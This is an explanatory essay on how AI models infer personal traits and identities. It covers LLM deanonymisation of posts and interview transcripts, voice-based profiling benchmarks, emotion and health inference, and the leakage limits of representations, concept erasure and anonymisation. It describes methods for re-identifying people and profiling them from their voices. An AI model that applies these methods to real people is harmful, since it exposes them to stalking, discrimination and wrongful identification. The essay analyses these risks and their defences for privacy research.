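The threshold trades *precision*, the share of claimed matches that are right, against *recall*, the share of people sought whom the process correctly finds. The process found about 55% of the people at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision. The search step alone found 26% and 4%, respectively, so most of the recall at high precision came from having a model compare the candidates. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

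At 90% precision, recall fell slowly as the number of accounts grew, from 68% among 1,000 to 55% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would be about 45% among a million.

Results were much poorer when there was less evidence. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match the sets using only the films and opinions mentioned. At 90% precision, they matched 8.5% of users overall. The rate rose from 3% for users with one film in common between the two sets to 48% for those with ten or more. A third test split users' whole Reddit histories into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them. With 10,000 candidates, the process matched a third of users at 99% precision.

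The researchers acknowledge that people who link to a LinkedIn profile are making little effort to hide their identity. They also note that in most of their tests everyone they searched for was in the pool, which makes precision look better than it might be in practice. Suppose an investigator searches for 1,000 people who all have an account in the pool. At 55% recall and 90% precision, the search returns 550 right matches and about 61 wrong ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 have an account and the number of wrong matches stays the same, it returns 55 right matches and 61 wrong ones, so more than half of its matches are wrong.

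One of the experiments used conversations that people had held for a stated purpose. The AI company Anthropic had an AI interview 125 scientists about how they use AI in their work, and it published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 scientists who talked about past research and had a web-searching model try to identify them. The model proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 to be correct. They had to check the names by hand and say they cannot be certain of the figure.

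That result weakens Crisis Text Line's first defence for sharing its conversations, which was that software had removed names and similar details. The same method would probably identify fewer texters, because a scientist describing an unusual project is easier to find than a teenager describing a quarrel at home. But a texter who mentioned a small town, a rare illness and a parent's job might reveal enough to be identified.

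### Traits from the sound of a voice

The HearSay benchmark tests what audio models can infer about speakers when told to ignore the words. It contains 22,064 clips, mostly from public lecture videos, and covers eight attributes. The researchers took facts about the lecturers from official biographies and public records, and people checked those facts against the source. For weight, age and health, the researchers used existing collections of recordings.

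They gave the clips to 13 audio models, with instructions to act as a forensic voice profiler and judge only by sound. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers and counted refusals as wrong. The table compares the results with chance. The number of options is the number of categories in the study's worked examples.

| Attribute | Options | Chance | Average, nine open models | Best of 13 models | Refusals, six models | Refusals with privacy prompt |
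|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% | 1.2% | 31.6% |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% | 5.2% | 58.0% |
| Income | 3 | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% | 27.8% | 99.9% |
| Social class | 3 | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% | 7.2% | 55.2% |
| Accent | 7 | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% | 17.1% | 37.7% |
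| Health | 2 | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 15.0% | 43.7% |

Gender is the only attribute that nearly every model can infer from voice. The best model did far better than chance on accent, education, income and age, but the nine models the researchers class as open-source averaged below chance on four attributes, partly because refusals counted as errors. This makes the comparison with chance rough. It is also rough because the published prompt asks for a category without listing the choices, so a model could be marked wrong for answering in different terms.

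The "best of 13" column also overstates performance, because it picks a different winner for each attribute after the results were known. To check whether the models' answers depended on the voice, the researchers also asked their questions with empty audio. MERaLiON came second on income, at 51.7%, but the distribution of its answers was much the same with or without a voice. The strongest models' answers did change in response to the audio.

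On the health question, the models had only two options, healthy and ill, and ten of the 13 scored between 40% and 50%, which is no better than random guessing. The 1,452 clips were recordings of coughs, laughs, sighs and similar noises rather than speech, so the result does not show whether a model could detect illness in a telephone call.

The researchers also gave the models transcripts instead of audio. For most attributes, the best score from a transcript was lower than both the best score from audio and random guessing. Their conclusion that the information comes solely from the voice goes a little too far, because a recording also captures the room, the microphone and the occasion. One model partly justified its guess that a speaker had a doctorate by citing the formal academic setting. The scores below random guessing are also odd, since a model that learns nothing from a transcript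 should do about as well as guessing. They may be low because the models gave vague answers or declined to guess.

Few of the open models refused often. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 20% of those about health. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61% of the income questions and almost none about gender, which it identified correctly 94% of the time.

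As a simple defence, the researchers added a note to the instructions of six models, telling them to be mindful of privacy and to avoid speculating about sensitive attributes unless the task required it. Refusals on income rose from 28% to almost 100%, while refusals on gender stayed under 1%. The note therefore stopped the models from guessing income, which most of them did badly, but not gender, which they did well. Even when one model refuses, a different model can still answer from the same recording.

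### Profiling with several models

In *The Man Behind the Sound*, a separate team, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), tried to infer more from audio by combining two models. Audio models process sound well but reason poorly, and language models have the opposite problem. The language model prompts the audio model to listen for particular clues, and the audio model makes a guess, such as "middle class". The language model then generates short true-or-false questions about clues that would support the guess, and prompts the audio model to guess again if its answers do not fit the guess. Finally, the language model combines the guesses from several clips of the same person.

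The team tested the system on 80 people and 12 attributes, including occupation, habits and marital status. It averaged 86.7 out of 100. The audio model Gemini 1.5 Pro alone scored 76.9, and the best language model working from a transcript and a written description of the sounds scored 69.6. For three of the 80 people, the team asked 50 volunteers to listen and guess. The volunteers averaged 67.3 and took about 35 minutes, while the system averaged 89.8 and took 8 minutes.

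These scores include partial credit for near misses on age, income and social class. For occupation, personality and habits, another model rates how similar the system's answer is to the correct one. A score of 87% therefore does not mean that the system is right 87% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the team invented the 80 people by taking real voices from a public collection, assigning them further attributes at random, and attaching clips that experts had picked as typical of those attributes. A high score shows that the system can recover the experts' idea of what a certain kind of person sounds like. The team also used 40 characters from television dramas, who at least have consistent lives, but scriptwriters and actors try to make characters easy to read.

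The experiment does show that background sound matters. A customer who calls from a shop floor or a nursery about a bill also sends the operator the sounds around her.

### Emotion

Accuracy in recognising emotion depends heavily on the recordings. In a preliminary test for *The Man Behind the Sound*, the audio model Qwen2-Audio identified the right emotion in 90.5% of clips from RAVDESS, a collection of studio recordings in which 24 actors perform eight emotions. Guessing would have been right about 11% of the time.

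Natural speech is much harder. A 2025 research challenge used clips from MSP-Podcast, a large collection of speech from public podcasts. The test set had 3,200 clips spread evenly over eight emotions, according to *MATER* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, so guessing would score about 12.5%. The organisers ranked entries by macro-F1, which scores each emotion on both false alarms and misses, then averages the scores. *ABHINAYA* (2025), a paper on the fourth-placed system, reports 32.9 for the organisers' baseline, 35.3 for its own best speech-only model and 41.8 for the full system, which used speech and text. An improved version reached 44.0 after the deadline. The RAVDESS and podcast results come from different models, so the gap does not show how far any single model's score would drop. But a complaint call is much more like podcast speech than acted studio speech.

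Even a perfect score would not show that a model knows what people feel, because the labels come from listeners, not from the speaker. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) explains that at least five listeners label each podcast clip and that the test leaves out clips on which they could not agree. Each remaining clip gets the label chosen by the majority (*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026)). The score therefore measures how well a model predicts the majority opinion of strangers on clips clear enough to produce one, but a call centre that ranks its customers by anger has to score the ambiguous calls too.

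Some researchers model the disagreement among listeners directly. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) trains a model to predict how listeners' votes divide among the emotions. This preserves the ambiguity of a clip, but the prediction still describes only how listeners heard the speaker.

It is also unclear whether the voice or the words reveal more about feeling. Sellers of tone analysis rely on the idea that a voice reveals feelings the words hide, as when somebody says "I'm fine" through gritted teeth. Results from the podcast challenge suggest that words matter more than this idea implies. Adding text raised *ABHINAYA*'s score from 35.3 to 41.8, but the full system also combined several models, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

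Both sides may be right about different things. The podcast listeners also rated how calm or active, and how negative or positive, each speaker sounded. A loud, fast voice suggests that someone is worked up, but a delighted caller can sound much like a furious one until she says what happened. The labels cannot settle the dispute because the listeners heard tone and words together. A model that reads only the words could often agree with them without detecting anything about the speaker beyond what the words disclosed.

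If much of the emotion listeners hear in speech comes from the words, a company that avoids the EU's workplace ban on emotion recognition by analysing transcripts instead of audio can still make some of the useful inferences about workers' emotions that the ban was meant to prevent.

### Health

The preliminary tests in *The Man Behind the Sound* are more informative about detecting illness from speech than HearSay's cough recordings. The team merged three collections of recordings of patients with six diseases and asked audio models to name the condition. Qwen2-Audio was right 48.8% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26.5%, and the older Qwen-Audio 4.3%, compared with 10.9% for guessing.

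A score of 48.8% is well above chance, but everyone in the recordings was a patient. The test therefore did not measure whether the models could pick out a few ill people among many healthy ones, as an operator screening its callers would need to do. The recordings also came from several merged collections. If each collection came from a different clinic with its own microphones, a model could have got part of its score by recognising the clinic rather than the illness.

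Whether a health inference is credible in principle depends on the condition. Mukundan and colleagues give a favourable example from medicine, the detection of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visibly damages the retina, so a photograph can show it directly. A disorder that impairs the muscles used in speaking can similarly be heard in the voice. Depression is harder to infer because it has no single vocal sign. Slow, flat speech on a complaint call could also come from exhaustion, a head cold or a long wait on hold.

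More recordings might not help. Mukundan and colleagues show that if two explanations fit everything one can observe equally well, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. Deciding requires a different kind of evidence, such as a doctor's examination.

Most researchers who train depression detectors have no such examination to rely on. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) discusses a well-known example, a 2017 study that paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire and share their Instagram photographs. A model then linked the colours of the pictures to the answers, and the researchers reported that they had found markers of depression. But the model had only learned to predict a questionnaire score, which a clinician would consider alongside interviews, medical history and physical tests before making a diagnosis.

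### How far to believe the claims

Engelmann and Nissenbaum use that example in a broader argument against what they call *privacy nihilism*, the resignation that follows from believing AI can infer "everything from everything". They think this belief overstates what AI can do, but they write that some privacy scholars have come to accept it. If it were true, it would make little sense for a law to protect health data more strictly than shopping data, because anyone could infer one from the other.

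They trace the exaggeration to what they call *conceptual overfitting*, which means forcing a complicated idea, such as political orientation or depression, onto whatever data are easy to get. It starts when developers collect convenient data even if the answer lies elsewhere, and continues when they label the data for training. Annotators may sort faces into a short list of racial categories and settle disagreements by majority vote, or developers may use a questionnaire in place of a diagnosis. Some projects also base one inference on another. In one study, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how somebody was walking, then used the walk to infer an emotion, so errors in the first step carried over into the second.

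Accuracy scores then make the result look objective. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a program that guesses Democrat or Republican from a face works if it is right 72% of the time, and say they do not know where to draw the line. They contrast this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from measurements contributed since 1971 by more than 50,000 biologists, who knew what they were measuring.

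This criticism is a good reason to distrust much of the evidence on emotion, depression and income, but it is weaker against the results on text. A person's home city and the name behind an account are facts. In their main test, Lermen and colleagues checked their matches against links that users had posted themselves, which leaves little room for a dispute about concepts. Engelmann and Nissenbaum wrote before that study appeared, but their criticism was never aimed at such facts.

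Customers can also take only limited comfort from their argument. A sales team that wants to know who will give in does not care whether a score measures depression, as long as people with high scores accept worse offers. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that an association can support useful forecasts in a particular setting without explaining anything. Conceptual overfitting is a strong reason not to call the score a diagnosis, but the score may still be profitable.

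Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that AI inference weakens any rule that depends only on the type of data. They favour a theory called *contextual integrity*, which also considers who is sharing the information, with whom and for what purpose. On that view, estimating a caller's depression from her voice is wrong, even if the estimate is inaccurate, because she gave her voice to a complaints department.

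### Why a wrong inference can still harm

An organisation that trusts a score will act on it even when it is wrong. Suppose that 5% of callers are depressed, and that a detector flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 callers, it flags 40 who are depressed and 190 who are not. If the organisation uses those flags to, for example, target a hard sell or refuse credit, most of the people affected will not be depressed.

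Errors can also fall on some groups more than others. In examples printed in HearSay, one model places a speaker in a lower social class because of "a noticeable accent and a less polished pronunciation", and another infers a low income from a rough, breathy voice. Both answers matched the records, but the same reasoning would misjudge a well-paid surgeon with the same accent every time she called.

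Naming the wrong person can be worse. In the first experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the model named 25 people who had not written the posts. An employer or stalker looking for the author might have held those people responsible for someone else's words.

People can seldom correct such mistakes because they do not know about them, and the organisation may not find out either. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a hiring program that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, and an employer that reads a low prediction as a lack of diligence. The employer mostly observes the people it hired, so a rejected applicant never gets the chance to prove the program wrong.

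A control that makes an inference less accurate therefore does not necessarily protect people. If software blurred the caller's voice so that the depression detector was right 60% of the time instead of 80%, the operator would learn less about her. But it could still run the detector on every call and act on the results, and it would be more likely to treat her wrongly as depressed or not depressed.

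## Why a useful representation reveals more than its task

Engineers have tried to get around the problem by sending the provider less information. In one design, the first part of the model runs on the customer's phone and turns her message into a representation, which is a list of numbers. The phone sends only this list to the provider, which runs the rest of the model. This protects her only if the representation contains little beyond what the task needs.

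Song and Shmatikov (2019) tested that condition in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a model to predict a Twitter user's age group from a single tweet, using about 46,000 tweets by 151 people. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common group. They then trained a second model to identify each tweet's author from the first model's representation alone. It picked the right person out of 151 in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for always choosing the most likely author.

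The age model learned to tell authors apart without being trained to, an effect Song and Shmatikov called *overlearning*. A model trained for one simple objective also learns to recognise things that are no part of it. To guess age from writing, a model has to pick up vocabulary, punctuation and topics, which also differ between writers of the same age. The researchers found direct signs of such shared features in face recognition, where the early layers of a gender model and a race model were very similar and became so early in training. Even a gender model trained on faces of only one race revealed the race of new faces about 61% of the time, compared with 62% for a model trained on all races and 43% for guessing.

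### Censoring, and using a model again

*Censoring*, the obvious remedy, worked badly on the tweets. It penalises the model during training whenever a second model succeeds in inferring the unwanted attribute from the representation. Accuracy in predicting age fell from 76% to 58%, while accuracy in identifying the author fell only from 38% to 34%. An attacker who learned to convert censored representations back into something like uncensored ones identified the author with nearly 37% accuracy.

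Censoring worked better on other data. One model was trained to judge whether a photograph showed an indoor or an outdoor scene, and its representation revealed the specific type of scene, out of 365, 31% of the time. A different censoring method cut that to 2%, while the model's accuracy on its own task fell by less than two percentage points. So censoring can work when the task needs little detail. But somebody has to name the attribute in advance and supply examples of it. The gender models show that a representation can also reveal attributes that never varied in the training data.

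Overlearning also makes a model easy to repurpose. Song and Shmatikov took the trained age model, kept its early stages, replaced its final stage with a new one, and trained it briefly on a small set of tweets labelled by author. When that set was 2% the size of the original data, the converted model's accuracy at identifying authors was 13 percentage points higher than that of a model trained from scratch on the same tweets. At 10%, the advantage was 7 points. Converting a model trained on medical records gave no such advantage, so the benefit depends on the data.

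An operator that deleted every complaint call but kept the model it had trained on them could therefore still have a head start on building a different detector. Crisis Text Line's deletion request to Loris left that possibility open because it covered the conversations but not any models. Song and Shmatikov concluded that nobody can list everything a model has learned, and that regulators should look at how organisations apply models instead.

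Speech models leak in a similar way. In *federated learning*, each phone trains a shared model on its owner's recordings and returns only the changes to the model's numbers. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, 2025) tried to read personal attributes from those changes after a phone had trained a transcription model on a single sentence. Each test had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

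| Attribute | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Speech disorder or none | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |

The samples were small (70 men for age, 15 speakers for the speech disorder), and the emotions were acted. Even so, it is surprising that sex leaked least, because it is the easiest of these traits to hear. The researchers' explanation is that the models had already been trained on many men and women, so a new speaker's sex had little effect on them, whereas an unfamiliar accent required large and distinctive corrections. They tested this by first training Wav2Vec2 on speakers with ten common accents. The attack had identified each of those accents at least 90% of the time, and afterwards it identified each at most 20%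 of the time. It still identified other accents, such as Japanese and Polish, almost perfectly.

### The least-privilege theorem

All these results concern particular models, and another training method might do better. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any method could. Least privilege is a rule from computer security that each program should have only the access its job requires. Several researchers had proposed applying the rule to representations, so that each would serve its purpose "and nothing else", but nobody had defined what that meant.

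Stadler and colleagues define the *utility* of a representation as how much it improves the best guess at the task label, the correct answer to the permitted task. They divide the chance of guessing correctly with the representation by the chance without it, then take the base-2 logarithm, so doubling the chance counts as one bit. They define the *inference gain* for any other attribute the same way, replacing the label with that attribute.

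Some inference is unavoidable because the correct label can itself reveal other facts, which Stadler and colleagues call *fundamental leakage*. If a complaint line sorts calls into "bereavement" and "other", no technique can deliver the first label and hide the death. The link can be less obvious. In a collection of face photographs, people had labelled men as "attractive" less often than women, so a service that reported only attractiveness would also reveal a little about sex. Providers cannot list every such link, but Stadler and colleagues suggest that they could at least test the attributes people care most about and publish the results. Song and Shmatikov did not account for fundamental leakage, and some of their 38% must come from it, because knowing an author's age group already rules out many of the 151 candidates.

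A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with limit γ if, for every attribute, seeing the representation as well as the label improves the best guess of that attribute by at most γ bits over seeing the label alone. An attribute here is anything that depends on the input, whether or not it has a name.

The theorem mainly assumes that no input rules out any label. This fits tasks on which people disagree, such as judging whether a caller is dissatisfied, and tasks where labelers sometimes make mistakes. Under that assumption, a representation that satisfies the principle with limit γ cannot have a utility above γ.

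Suppose a task has two equally common answers and the representation allows 90% accuracy. Its utility is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. Any representation this useful must also leak at least 0.85 bits about some other attribute, which means an attacker who has the representation and the label can guess that attribute correctly about 1.8 times as often as one who has only the label.

The proof combines three facts. First, there is a largest possible inference gain over all attributes, and an earlier theorem gives a formula for it. Second, knowing the label would normally reduce this maximum by ruling out some inputs, which leaves the representation less to add, but the maximum stays the same if every label is possible for every input. Third, the label is an attribute that an attacker can guess from the representation, so the gain for the label cannot exceed the maximum. The utility is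 therefore at most the largest gain that remains when the label is known. The second step needs only one label that is possible for every input, so a catch-all category such as "general enquiry" would be enough.

### What kind of attribute leaks

The theorem guarantees that an attribute exists but does not identify it, so the attribute might not be health, emotion or anything else a customer would mind revealing.

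A toy example of a complaint line shows how contrived it can be. The representation is a single digit, 1 if a call sounds like a billing dispute and 0 if it sounds like a technical fault, and both are equally common. Staff file each call as "billing" or "fault" and agree with the digit nine times in ten. The utility is 0.85 bits, as in the earlier example. The calls under each label fall into ten equally common kinds. One kind contains all the calls where label and digit disagree, and the remaining calls are split at random among the other nine.

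Someone who sees only the label guesses the kind correctly 10% of the time. If she also sees the digit, she spots the disagreement in 10% of the calls and is then certain of the kind. In the other 90%, she guesses among nine kinds and is right one time in nine, which adds another 10% of all calls. Her success rate doubles to 20%, which is more than the theorem requires, although she has learned only that some calls sound different from how the staff filed them.

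If staff and digit disagreed only once in a million calls, the same trick would work with a million kinds, and her success rate would rise from one in a million to two in a million. A ratio treats that as a doubling too. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) proved the earlier theorem in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. They defend the ratio because they had in mind secrets such as passwords, which are already hard to guess. The ratio also suits the question of who wrote a message. For a yes-or-no fact about a caller, the rise in percentage points is usually more informative to her.

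The theorem therefore shows that a useful representation must reveal something beyond its task, whatever the training method. It gives little support to the fear that every useful representation exposes people's health. Testing that fear requires looking at attributes people can name.

Stadler and colleagues tested how much a representation reveals beyond its task, using 13,143 face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling, pale skin, oval face and male. For different pairings of 12 of these attributes, they trained a model on one and measured how much its representation improved guesses at the other, beyond what the first label revealed. For every task, the gain was larger for at least one other attribute than for the task itself. A model trained to detect smiles helped an attacker guess whether the person was white, and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about the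 person's sex.

For each task, the researchers then censored the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but each time the gain for another attribute exceeded the gain for the task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. They saw the same trade-off with a different type of model, with a large set of Texas hospital records, and when the attacker had only the training updates.

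These are ordinary attributes, not contrived ones, so the experiments add evidence that the theorem cannot provide. However, the task's own gain can be easy to exceed. If 80% of faces in a collection share a feature, a model that detects it with 95% accuracy has a utility of only 0.25 bits, and a modest improvement in guessing another attribute can exceed that. The researchers also chose labels on which people would disagree, to match the theorem's assumption, so an attacker who recovers the label "attractive" learns an annotator's opinion.

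### Why short outputs are safer

The same mathematics supplies a limit on what an attacker can learn. If an output has only k possible values, it can improve the best guess about any attribute at most k-fold. Issa and colleagues state this as a basic property of their measure, and the proof takes one line. Let z stand for the output and s for the value the attacker guesses:

P(right guess) = Σ_z max_s P(s, z) ≤ Σ_z max_s P(s) = k × max_s P(s)

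For each output value, the attacker guesses the most likely s given that output. The probability that this s and this output occur together is at most the probability of s alone, which is at most the success rate of the best guess made without seeing any output. Adding these probabilities over all k output values shows that the attacker's success rate is at most k times the rate without any output. This limit holds for any attacker, and the same argument works if she already knows the task label.

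Errors lower the limit further. Issa and colleagues calculate that a yes-or-no answer that is wrong at random with probability p multiplies the chance that any guess is right by at most 2(1 − p). At a 10% error rate, the limit is a factor of 1.8, and at 50% the answer reveals nothing.

Each additional output multiplies the limit. Two yes-or-no answers have four possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. The table applies this to an attacker trying to identify which of a million equally likely customers made a call.

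| What the provider receives | Possible values | Best possible chance of naming the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| "Billing" or "fault" | 2 | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 101 in 1,000,000 |
| "Billing" or "fault" for each of ten calls by the same person | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 768 numbers of 32 bits each | 2 to the power 24,576 | no limit |

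The last row is a representation of typical length. Its limit is too large to rule anything out, but that does not prove that the 768 numbers identify the caller. Finding out requires running attacks, and a failed attack shows only that one method failed. A two-way routing label needs no such test because it cannot contain enough information to identify the caller. The limits for repeated calls are also worst cases. A customer whose ten calls all concern billing reveals much less than the limit for ten calls.

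The same reasoning distinguishes two tasks that the operator would describe in the same words. Routing a complaint needs a short label, while summarising it needs sentences, and even a short paragraph has so many possible wordings that the limit is useless. Much of what a summary reveals is also fundamental leakage, because a correct summary of a call about an unpaid bill may have to mention that the caller lost her job.

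A short output can still reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. A guess at a caller's sex has about a 50% chance of being right, and doubling that chance gives certainty, so one digit is enough to reveal the caller's sex if the digit depends on it. The measure also averages over all outputs, and a rare output can reveal a great deal when it occurs, as the "bereavement" label does. The limit restricts how much information gets through but not which facts. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) shows that a provider can exploit this by training a classifier whose permitted score also secretly carries a second attribute.

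Providers would have to adopt narrow outputs in real systems, and someone would have to check them. Both depend more on engineering and incentives than on mathematics.

### When the label is exact

Stadler and colleagues' theorem does not apply when the input fully determines the label. For example, the message alone determines whether it contains an invoice number, so a phone can check this and send just the answer. The provider then learns only the label and what can be inferred from it.

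This exception covers more cases than it seems to. "Is this call about billing?" has no exact answer, but "what does version 4 of the routing program output for this call?" does. If the customer agrees to reveal the program's output, rather than what the staff would have decided, then sending only that output reveals exactly what she agreed to. In the toy example, the extra leakage came entirely from comparing the program's output with the staff's decision. The theorem is most damaging to designs in which the phone sends a rich representation so that the provider can choose or refine the final step later, and that flexibility is the main reason to send a representation at all.

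### Naming what to hide

Another option is to protect a short list of attributes instead of all of them. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives conditions under which a transformation can remove all information about one named attribute. The transformed representation keeps at most the information that the original held beyond that attribute. In the paper's setting, where the original fully determines the attribute, erasing an evenly split yes-or-no attribute removes at least one bit, which is little for a representation of hundreds of numbers. However, real data may not allow a transformation that loses so little, and the task may need the lost bits. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) addresses the second problem by defining the most that a representation can reveal about a chosen task while revealing nothing about a named attribute.

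Older methods for hiding an attribute mainly stopped simple attackers that add up weighted numbers, while recent ones come closer to stopping any attacker. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method designed to resist more complex attackers as well. It reports that representations lose less of their usefulness under this method when they come from more capable models, which separate attributes more cleanly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) adds conditions under which protection is perfect, but one of them is that a model can reconstruct the original representation without error, which real models do only approximately.

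*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a difficulty that better methods do not remove. The paper builds on Stadler and colleagues' distinction between what the label reveals and what the representation adds. It uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had invasive treatment. The two are correlated, with a collapsed lung in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

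He and colleagues applied a standard eraser, which makes the average representation identical for patients with and without tubes. They scored attacks by the chance of ranking a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, so guessing scores 0.5. An attack on the erased representations scored 0.804, while somebody who knew only the diagnosis would score 0.886. Under a common kind of audit, that lower score would have been taken to show that the release revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the erasure.

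The eraser caused part of this. A useful score for collapsed lungs will be higher, on average, for patients with tubes, because more of them have collapsed lungs. To make the averages equal, the eraser has to lower the scores of patients with tubes relative to patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then see the difference. He and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the task and the attribute are statistically related. Even with a perfect eraser, a representation that hides the attribute completely across the whole population, and still carries information about the task, must reveal the attribute among people with the same label.

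For purpose limitation, the relevant attacker knows the label, because the provider that performs the task always learns the answer. An eraser should therefore hide the attribute among people with the same label, without removing what the label itself reveals. He and colleagues built one that does this for simple attackers. The standard eraser lowered a simple model's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while theirs lowered it to 0.865. With their eraser, the tube was no easier or harder to detect than before, since the attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.767. The realistic evidence covers one hospital and one pair of labels, with few patients who had a tube and no collapsed lung. They also tested 85 pairs of attributes on face photographs, where the standard eraser left more than 90% of the leakage among people with the same label.

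A list of protected attributes thus makes the goal possible in principle, but the customer has to trust whoever writes it. The list may have gaps, as Meta's list of topics excluded from advertising does, and it cannot include inferences that nobody has thought of yet. Altering a voice before it leaves the phone depends on such a list, usually with the speaker's identity at the top.

### Accepting a worse answer

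The remaining option is to make the representation less useful. If 70% accuracy on a balanced task is enough, the utility falls from 0.85 bits to about 0.49, and the theorem no longer rules out a limit of that size for every attribute. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives a related result for language models split between a phone and a provider. The shared numbers cannot hold more information about the right answer than about the prompt. This constraint is weaker because the information about the prompt might be only what the answer requires.

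*Differential privacy* limits what a representation can reveal about any attribute, without requiring a list of attributes to protect. In the version relevant here, the phone adds randomness before sending anything, so that any two inputs would produce a given output with similar probability. Stadler and colleagues prove that a representation with this guarantee also satisfies the least-privilege principle with the same limit, so the same upper bound on utility applies to it. Some researchers had hoped that least-privilege representations would be an alternative that lost less utility.

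In practice, differential privacy requires more errors than a limit on the average improvement in guessing. Suppose the phone works out the correct routing label but deliberately sends the wrong one a tenth of the time. On average, seeing the label makes a correct guess about the caller at most 1.8 times as likely. But a billing call is nine times as likely as a fault call to produce the output "billing", and differential privacy limits that ratio. To bring it down to 1.8, the phone could send the correct label only 64% of the time. The extra errors protect the customer against rare but revealing outputs, which the average overlooks.

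Differential privacy works much better for statistics than for individual cases. An operator that wants to know what share of its calls concern billing can collect a million randomised labels, and the errors largely cancel out. A customer who disputes a bill needs the right answer for one call, and the error in a single label can't be averaged out.

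## Removing information before it is shared

Under the rule of *data minimisation*, an organisation may collect, share and keep only the personal data it needs for its declared purpose. Handling a complaint requires the caller's words but seldom the sound of her voice, so the operator could keep a transcript and discard the recording. If somebody still has to hear the call, software can give the caller a different voice. It can also rewrite her words so that they reveal less.

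The protection depends on who does the removal and when. An operator that removes information from recordings on its own computers protects the caller from the companies it shares them with and from new uses it might later think of itself, but it has already received the originals.

### Keeping only the transcript

A transcript contains no pitch, timbre, loudness or background noise, so nobody can match it against a stored voice or measure anger in the speaker's tone. An accent shows only where it affects grammar or word choice. In the HearSay tests, models that received transcripts instead of audio guessed most traits worse than chance.

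HearSay's clips came mostly from lectures, though, and lecturers say little about themselves. A customer on a call may explain that she missed the bill because she was in hospital, or that she can't afford another mistake before her next benefit payment. Models infer a great deal from such remarks. Much of the emotion that listeners hear in a call also comes from words like "This is the third time I've rung about this", which convey anger in any voice.

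Transcription software can mark pauses, laughter and the time each word began, and each of these details preserves some information about how the person spoke. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the lengths of speech sounds helped to identify speakers even after software had replaced their voices. Word timings are coarser and would probably reveal less, but a complaint handler doesn't need them.

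Discarding the audio can make disputes harder to resolve. If the customer later insists that the agent promised her a refund, the recording would settle the matter, but a transcript with one wrong word might not. An operator therefore has a legitimate reason to keep the audio for as long as a dispute can last, and during that time somebody could analyse it.

### Giving the caller another voice

*Speaker anonymisation* alters a recording so that the words remain but nobody can recognise the speaker. It suits cases where a transcript won't do, for example when a supervisor has to hear how an agent handled a call. Most methods try to split speech into what the person said, how she said it and whose voice it was, and then replace the voice. One system, which the organisers of a competition called the VoicePrivacy Challenge offer to entrants as a starting point, works as follows:

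1. *Content.* A speech recogniser turns the recording into a sequence of speech sounds.
2. *Prosody.* Other software measures the pitch, loudness and length of each sound. Together these make up the melody and rhythm of speech, or *prosody*.
3. *Speaker.* A model condenses the voice into a list of numbers, much like a voiceprint.
4. *Replacement.* The system discards that list and generates an artificial one that differs from it by at least a set amount. It also multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, to disturb the speaker's habits of intonation.
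5. *Rebuilding.* A speech synthesiser produces a new recording from the speech sounds, the altered prosody and the artificial voice.

The method works only as well as the system separates the caller's voice from the content of the speech. This system copies the length of every sound into the new recording, so the caller's rhythm remains. An accent depends partly on which sounds a speaker uses, so some of it can pass through as content.

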